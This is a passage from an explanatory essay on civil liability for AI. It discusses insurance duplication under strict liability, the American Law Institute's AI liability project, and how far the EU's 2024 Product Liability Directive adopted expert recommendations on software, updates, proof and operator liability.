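| Paid by the liability insurer | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Insurance cost per owner | $55 | $90 |

Each owner pays $35 more. The table already includes the saving in medical bills, but owners also avoid the pain and disruption of ten injuries. If they value avoiding that harm at $100,000 per injury, the benefit is $1 million, or $10 per owner, so strict liability leaves each owner $25 worse off. On the same assumptions, strict liability would have to prevent at least 23 injuries a year to make owners better off.

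The result depends on how the example treats the second payment. Victims receive the $45 per owner that goes to the liability insurer on top of their health cover, so the money is not lost. Geistfeld argues that people would not choose to buy this extra cover, which is plausible for medical bills but less so for lost wages or pain, which health insurance does not pay for. Victims without health insurance gain much more from a liability claim. And if health insurers can reclaim their costs from the liability insurer, health premiums should fall and most of the duplication should disappear, apart from the cost of processing the claims. The strength of the argument therefore depends on empirical facts about insurance.

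Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), also starts from victims' own insurance but reaches the opposite conclusion for physical harm. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid those products. Logue would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from the use of AI. He proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed scales of benefits and no tort claims for the injuries it covers. Fixed benefits might control some of the cost that worries Geistfeld, but they would not by themselves stop two policies from paying for the same medical bill. Logue rejects enterprise liability for financial AI because many customers can lose money at once when markets fall, and insurers cannot spread that risk.

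There is also a dispute about whether businesses will be able to buy the insurance. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about its availability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies cover many AI losses without mentioning them, which Abraham and Sharkey call "silent" cover. They expect policies written specifically for AI to grow as cyber insurance did, which started small and became a US business worth $16.6 billion. They also advise courts to treat each type of harm separately, so that doubts about insuring one do not affect the others.

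So far the evidence is mixed. Tufts Now reported in *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that some insurers have excluded certain AI incidents from their policies. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, considers this a serious problem because insurers can use lower premiums to reward companies that manage their risks. Exclusions reduce silent cover, but they may also create demand for the separate AI policies that Abraham and Sharkey expect, so a few years of exclusions would not prove them wrong.

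Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right that insurers will offer enough cover, Geistfeld's argument about duplication could still hold. He asks whether the people who ultimately pay for that cover want it, and a thriving market in AI liability insurance could produce the duplication he describes.

### Distributors and operators

Geistfeld's position on distributors may seem to conflict with the view of the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, to which his three European co-editors belonged, but the two are compatible. The group endorsed strict liability for the operators of some risky technologies. A distributor supplies an AI system commercially, while an operator controls the risk of running it and benefits from doing so. If a delivery robot knocks someone over, the company that sold the robot is the distributor and the delivery company is the operator. A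 legislator could make the delivery company strictly liable and still require the victim to prove a defect when suing the seller.

The argument about duplicate insurance applies to operators to some extent. The delivery company would buy liability insurance and charge its customers more, and many people hit by its robots would already have health cover. However, the European experts had in mind strict liability for a limited class of dangers, which would produce fewer additional claims than strict liability for every commercial distributor of AI. In countries such as Germany and Austria, social insurers can also reclaim the cost of treatment from the person liable. Liability there mostly moves the medical cost from one insurer to another, so the American argument about paying twice has less force.

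### The American Law Institute project

Geistfeld now has a chance to influence how American courts handle these questions. In October 2024 the Council of the American Law Institute approved a project on civil liability for AI and appointed him to lead the drafting as its Reporter. According to the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It excludes defamation, privacy and copyright because they raise different legal questions and the Institute has separate projects on them. The Institute may consider a broader approach later.

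The project takes the form of principles because, as Geistfeld said at the launch, there were not yet enough court decisions to restate. The Institute addresses its principles mainly to legislatures, agencies and private bodies, but they can also guide courts where the law is very new. When the project launched, most lawsuits over generative AI concerned copyright and privacy, which it leaves out. Later suits over chatbot-related suicides concern deaths, so the project's limit to physical harm has proved less restrictive than it first seemed.

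*AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, says he aims to work out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The topics include whether AI is a product or a service and how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. He thinks courts can learn how to handle causation from litigation over drugs and toxic substances, where they have long had to deal with probabilities.

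Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who later joined Geistfeld as a Reporter, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, partly because product liability may not cover models that developers release openly or use only internally. He would add a malfunction rule to negligence law. If a model does something closely resembling a crime, or clearly falls short of the safety that people may legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Geistfeld also uses expectations of safety to identify a malfunction, but for him a malfunction leads to strict liability, whereas Ramakrishnan's rule only helps the victim prove negligence. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that AI also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

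Participants in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* include Wendehorst, Sharkey, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The latest draft listed on the Institute's public pages is for an online meeting of advisers and members on 26 June 2026. The Institute makes the drafts available only to members and project participants.

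## What did the book recommend, and how much of it became EU law?

The volume's recommendations come from two of its three texts: the Expert Group Report, with 34 key findings, and the Software Study. Most of what they proposed for manufacturers is now EU law, but their proposals for operators and for fault-based liability are not.

The relevant law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (the 2024 Directive). It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 Directive still covers older products.

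Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary national laws. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that with less than four months left, only three of the 27 had finished, namely Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to finish in the autumn, so the count at the deadline should be higher. Victims normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has implemented it.

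### Software and its updates

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted producers to be strictly liable for defective products, both digital and physical. Wendehorst and Duller worked out what that would involve in the volume edited by Geistfeld and colleagues. Their Principles 1 and 6 would extend product liability to standalone software, including software supplied as a service, whether customised or off the shelf. They added that new rules written only for software might be preferable.

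EU legislators chose to extend the existing law by including software in the definition of "product". How the software is supplied doesn't matter, according to the preamble to the final pre-signature text of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). A chatbot that people reach only through a browser is therefore a product in the EU. American courts are still working out whether such a chatbot is a product under their law.

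The Software Study's definition covered "mere data", but the 2024 Directive excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. A live traffic feed that a navigation system needs to work counts as a component, but a map sold separately as a file may fall outside the law. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. The Software Study also recommended exceptions for open development. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is still liable for its defects.

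The experts recommended that a producer should remain liable for defects that appear after sale, as long as it still controls updates or upgrades. The 2024 Directive does almost exactly this. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. It has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through another company.

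The directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates. But a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous security flaw and didn't is liable for the resulting injury. If the owner ignored an available fix, the manufacturer may owe less or nothing.

The Software Study went further than the directive on software from other companies. A producer would have been responsible for any program it described as suitable for its device, and in case of doubt the law would have presumed that it had done so. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable only if it authorised or consented to the other company's software, and recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent. In the preamble's example, the manufacturer of a television advertised as including a video app is liable if the app is defective, even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website.

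### The development risk defence

The experts wanted no development risk defence for these later defects. The European Parliament and Council kept the defence but narrowed it. The manufacturer must prove that even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect, and the relevant period can now include the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control.

Suppose that three years after a household robot's launch, researchers discover a new way to make it misread its surroundings. If the manufacturer still updates the robot but does nothing about the discovery, it would probably struggle to use the defence for an accident in the fourth year. This is somewhat arguable, because the article refers to knowledge at launch "or" during the period of control. However, the preamble's main explanation mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter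 reading.

Member states may also keep existing exclusions of the defence, or add new ones for specific categories of products where the public interest justifies it. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The law in some countries therefore still matches the experts' recommendation, and a manufacturer could be liable for the same robot in Finland but not in Germany.

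### Proof, logs and disclosure

Under the Expert Group's proposal, a victim would first have to prove that the technology had caused the harm. If proving a defect was then disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer would have to prove that there was none. The experts were more cautious about causation, which the victim would normally still have to prove. Courts could make this easier after weighing factors such as how likely the technology was to have contributed to the harm and how far anyone could reconstruct what it did.

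The 2024 Directive leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. The preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle.

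If the defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes the causal link. When a claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving her case despite disclosure, she need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume what she has shown to be likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes her case difficult.

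This rule is less favourable to claimants than the experts' proposal in one respect, because the claimant must show that a defect is likely before the manufacturer has to disprove it. But the presumption can cover causation as well as the defect. It could make a large difference in countries with a high standard of proof, such as Austria, where evidence that would normally fail might be enough for the presumption. The effect depends largely on how courts interpret "likely" and "excessive". Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted the second condition in less demanding language, and it is unclear whether the directive allows that.

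The experts proposed "logging by design" to secure evidence. Producers would have to equip a product to record its operation where such records are typically essential for finding out what happened, as long as the cost and the effect on other people's rights were acceptable. If the records were missing, or the victim couldn't get reasonable access to them, a court would presume whatever the records would have helped to prove. An operator who lost a case because the product kept no logs could recover the money from the producer.

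The 2024 Directive imposes no general duty to log, but a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that another law requires. If no law requires logs from a robot mower, its manufacturer can leave them out without triggering this presumption.

The disclosure rules are closer to what the experts wanted. Once a claimant has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges must be able to protect trade secrets. They can also order a defendant to present technical material in an understandable form, since raw server logs would be of little use to most claimants. The European Parliament and Council expect this to include compiling new documents where necessary.

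### Components and lost data

Two of the volume's recommendations deal with products that work together. Suppose a family buys a smart smoke alarm from one company and a home hub from another, which the companies market as a set. A fire breaks out, no alarm sounds, and the family can prove that one of the devices failed but not which. The experts would make both companies liable for the whole loss if the devices formed a "commercial and technological unit". To decide whether they did, the experts would look at joint marketing, how far the devices depended on each other, and how exclusive the combination was. Principle 5 of the Software Study would have much the same effect for components that their producers recommend running together.

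The 2024 Directive has no equivalent. Its rule on joint liability applies only when each company is already liable. If one manufacturer had built the hub and alarm as a single product, it would be liable for both, and the family wouldn't need to know which part failed. With separate products, the family must rely on the Directive's presumptions, and if the evidence points equally to both companies, it may not show that either product was likely defective. This is probably the clearest case of legislators leaving out a useful proposal about manufacturers.

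The enacted rule on data is in some ways more generous to victims than the recommendation. The experts would have allowed liability for lost data in four situations: under a contract, where the loss infringed a property right or similar interest, where someone broke a law meant to prevent such damage, or where someone intended harm. The directive makes a manufacturer strictly liable when a defective product destroys or corrupts private data. A victim who can restore the files from a backup free of charge may have no financial loss to claim.

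Owners cannot claim for data they use for work, even if they also use it privately, but they can claim for physical property unless they use it only for work. So if a faulty charger destroys a freelancer's laptop, she can claim for the laptop and the family photographs on it, but not for her clients' files.

### A fire caused by an update

An example shows how these rules fit together. A family buys a heating controller, and two years later the manufacturer updates its software. The update makes the boiler overheat, causing a fire that damages the house.

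The controller is clearly a product under the 1985 Directive, but as the European Commission explained, the defect had to be present when the product was put on the market. The manufacturer can show that the controller worked safely for two years and that the fault came with the update. The family could reply that the controller was defective from the start because it accepted dangerous instructions, or that the update was itself a defective product. Both arguments are uncertain, the second because it was doubtful whether software counted as a product. The family might have to prove negligence instead.

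Under the volume's recommendations, the family would have a much stronger case. The manufacturer controlled the update, so it would not matter when the defect arose or whether anyone could have discovered it. If the family proved that the controller caused the fire but could not reasonably prove what was wrong with the code, the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe. Missing logs would also count against the manufacturer.

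The 2024 Directive reaches the same result in most cases. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale, because it controlled the update. The family can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test records, and a boiler that overheats in normal use may well count as an obvious malfunction. They can claim for damage to the house and its contents, but not to the controller itself. The family's main remaining risk is the development risk defence, which would be hard to establish for an ordinary programming error that testing could have revealed.

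But if the family bought the controller in January 2025 and the update arrived in January 2027, the 1985 Directive appears to apply, because the controller reached the market before the changeover. Under the preamble to the 2024 Directive, however, a substantial modification through software counts as making the product available or putting it into service at the time of the change. The family could argue that a major update brought the old controller under the new law, or that the update was itself a new software product. Courts may have to decide this often in the next few years, since millions of older devices will keep receiving updates.

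### Strict liability for operators

The experts' most ambitious proposal was strict liability for operators. It would apply, for example, to technology that is used in non-private environments and could typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. They also recommended considering compulsory insurance for the more serious risks.

They distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator mainly decides on and benefits from the technology's use, like a delivery company with a fleet of pavement robots. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support, like a company that runs the robots' navigation software. Whichever has more control over the risk would be strictly liable.

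The German tort scholar Gerhard Wagner is among the critics of the backend operator concept. The backend operator will often be the manufacturer, which is already liable for defects. As an operator it would also be liable for accidents without any defect, so the defect requirement would lose most of its importance for many connected products. An injured pedestrian would also have to find out which company had more control, and that may depend on contracts and technical arrangements she has never seen. The experts could answer the first objection by saying that whoever controls a danger should pay for it, even if that company is also the manufacturer, but this would not help the pedestrian identify the right company. Making both operators liable to her and letting them divide the cost afterwards would be simpler.

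The 2024 Directive includes none of this and leaves operators' liability to national law. It does treat a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A firm that builds and runs its own robotaxis can therefore be liable even if it never sells a car, but only if a defect caused the harm.

The European Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in October 2020. The Commission considered the idea, together with compulsory insurance, but postponed it in its proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022). Its main reasons were that national legal traditions differed and that the products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely available. Most businesses it consulted also thought strict liability disproportionate, although consumer groups, academic institutions and citizens strongly supported it. The Commission planned to reconsider the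 question five years after member states had implemented the proposal.

The experts also proposed a test for judging a machine's performance, which the analogy with human helpers otherwise lacks. Courts would initially hold the machine to the human standard. Once machines outperformed people, courts would compare the machine with comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. This too remains only a recommendation.

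### The proposal on fault

For fault-based claims, the experts recommended reversing the burden of proof when proving fault would be disproportionately difficult and expensive for the victim. The European Commission feared that higher liability risks would slow innovation and the use of AI, so it rejected a reversal and proposed two weaker measures.

The first would let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. A victim could seek the order even before suing, if she had a plausible claim and had already asked for the evidence without success. If a defendant in a lawsuit disobeyed the order, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

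The second was a rebuttable presumption of causation. Suppose the cleaning company in the earlier example had ignored the instructions and sent the robot that hit the pram outside its permitted area. The family would have to prove this breach and show that the robot's failure to stop injured the baby. If it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the robot's behaviour, the court would presume that it had. The company could rebut this by showing that the robot would also have failed to stop for the pram inside the permitted area. A failure to file paperwork with a regulator would not trigger the presumption.

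Against a provider of high-risk AI, the presumption would also have applied only if the provider had breached certain AI Act requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the system wasn't high-risk, the court would first have had to find that proving causation was excessively difficult. Private users would have faced the presumption only if they had interfered with the system's operation or failed to set conditions that they were required and able to set. The passer-by injured by a carefully maintained robot mower would have gained nothing, because the owner was not at fault.

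Even this modest proposal failed. Parliament stopped work on it until the AI Act was finished. A September 2024 study recommended replacing the proposal with a broader regulation on software liability, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's running history of the proposal. In May 2025 the internal market committee called a directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it.

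By then the Commission had already announced, in its work programme of 11 February 2025, that it planned to withdraw the proposal. It gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The announcement followed the Paris AI summit, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) noted that the proposal's prospects had looked poor before then. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), appeared on 6 October. Parliament's history of the file ends there and lists no successor.

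### Influence and resemblance

The best evidence that the volume influenced legislation concerns the proposal that failed. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the preparatory work to the creation of the expert group in 2018 and named the Comparative Study as one of three further studies that complemented the group's report. The Commission also cited the study in its impact assessment, on points including national differences in who must prove fault and the usual justification for strict liability. These citations show that officials used the study as a description of existing law. The proposed solution couldn't have come from the study, because it made no recommendations.

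The evidence of influence on the 2024 Directive is mostly resemblance. The directive's rule on updates is so close to the experts' finding, including its emphasis on the producer's control, that coincidence seems unlikely. Wendehorst and Duller had also presented their draft to Commission officials. But many other people had argued that software should count as a product. The directive's preamble mentions neither the Expert Group Report nor the Software Study, though this proves little because EU laws seldom credit academic advice.

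### Whether the enacted rules are enough

Andrea Bertolini, an Italian legal scholar, argued in 2025 that the revised rules still give too little protection to people harmed by AI. The think tank CEPS (2025) reached a similar conclusion about both the 2024 Directive and national law, and also considered the withdrawn proposal too cautious. It gave the examples of a hiring tool that discriminates, a diagnostic system that makes a fatal error, and a generative AI tool that defames someone.

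Under the directive, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves lead to liability, and damage to reputation isn't on its list of recognised damage either. The job applicant and the defamed person must therefore rely on other laws. The family in the fatal diagnosis example has a stronger claim under the directive, because the software is a product, death is a recognised form of damage, and the family can seek disclosure and use the presumptions.

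The best defence of the enacted text is that it concentrates on physical injury and property damage, where strict liability is easiest to justify, and gives the victim a defendant she can realistically sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, against the company that stores and ships the product. No contract or national law can cap what she recovers. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and the rules of proof are easier for her. For someone injured by a defective robot, the enacted text is probably worth more than the withdrawn proposal would have been. It does much less for someone injured by a robot that was working correctly, which is the case the experts designed strict operator liability to cover.
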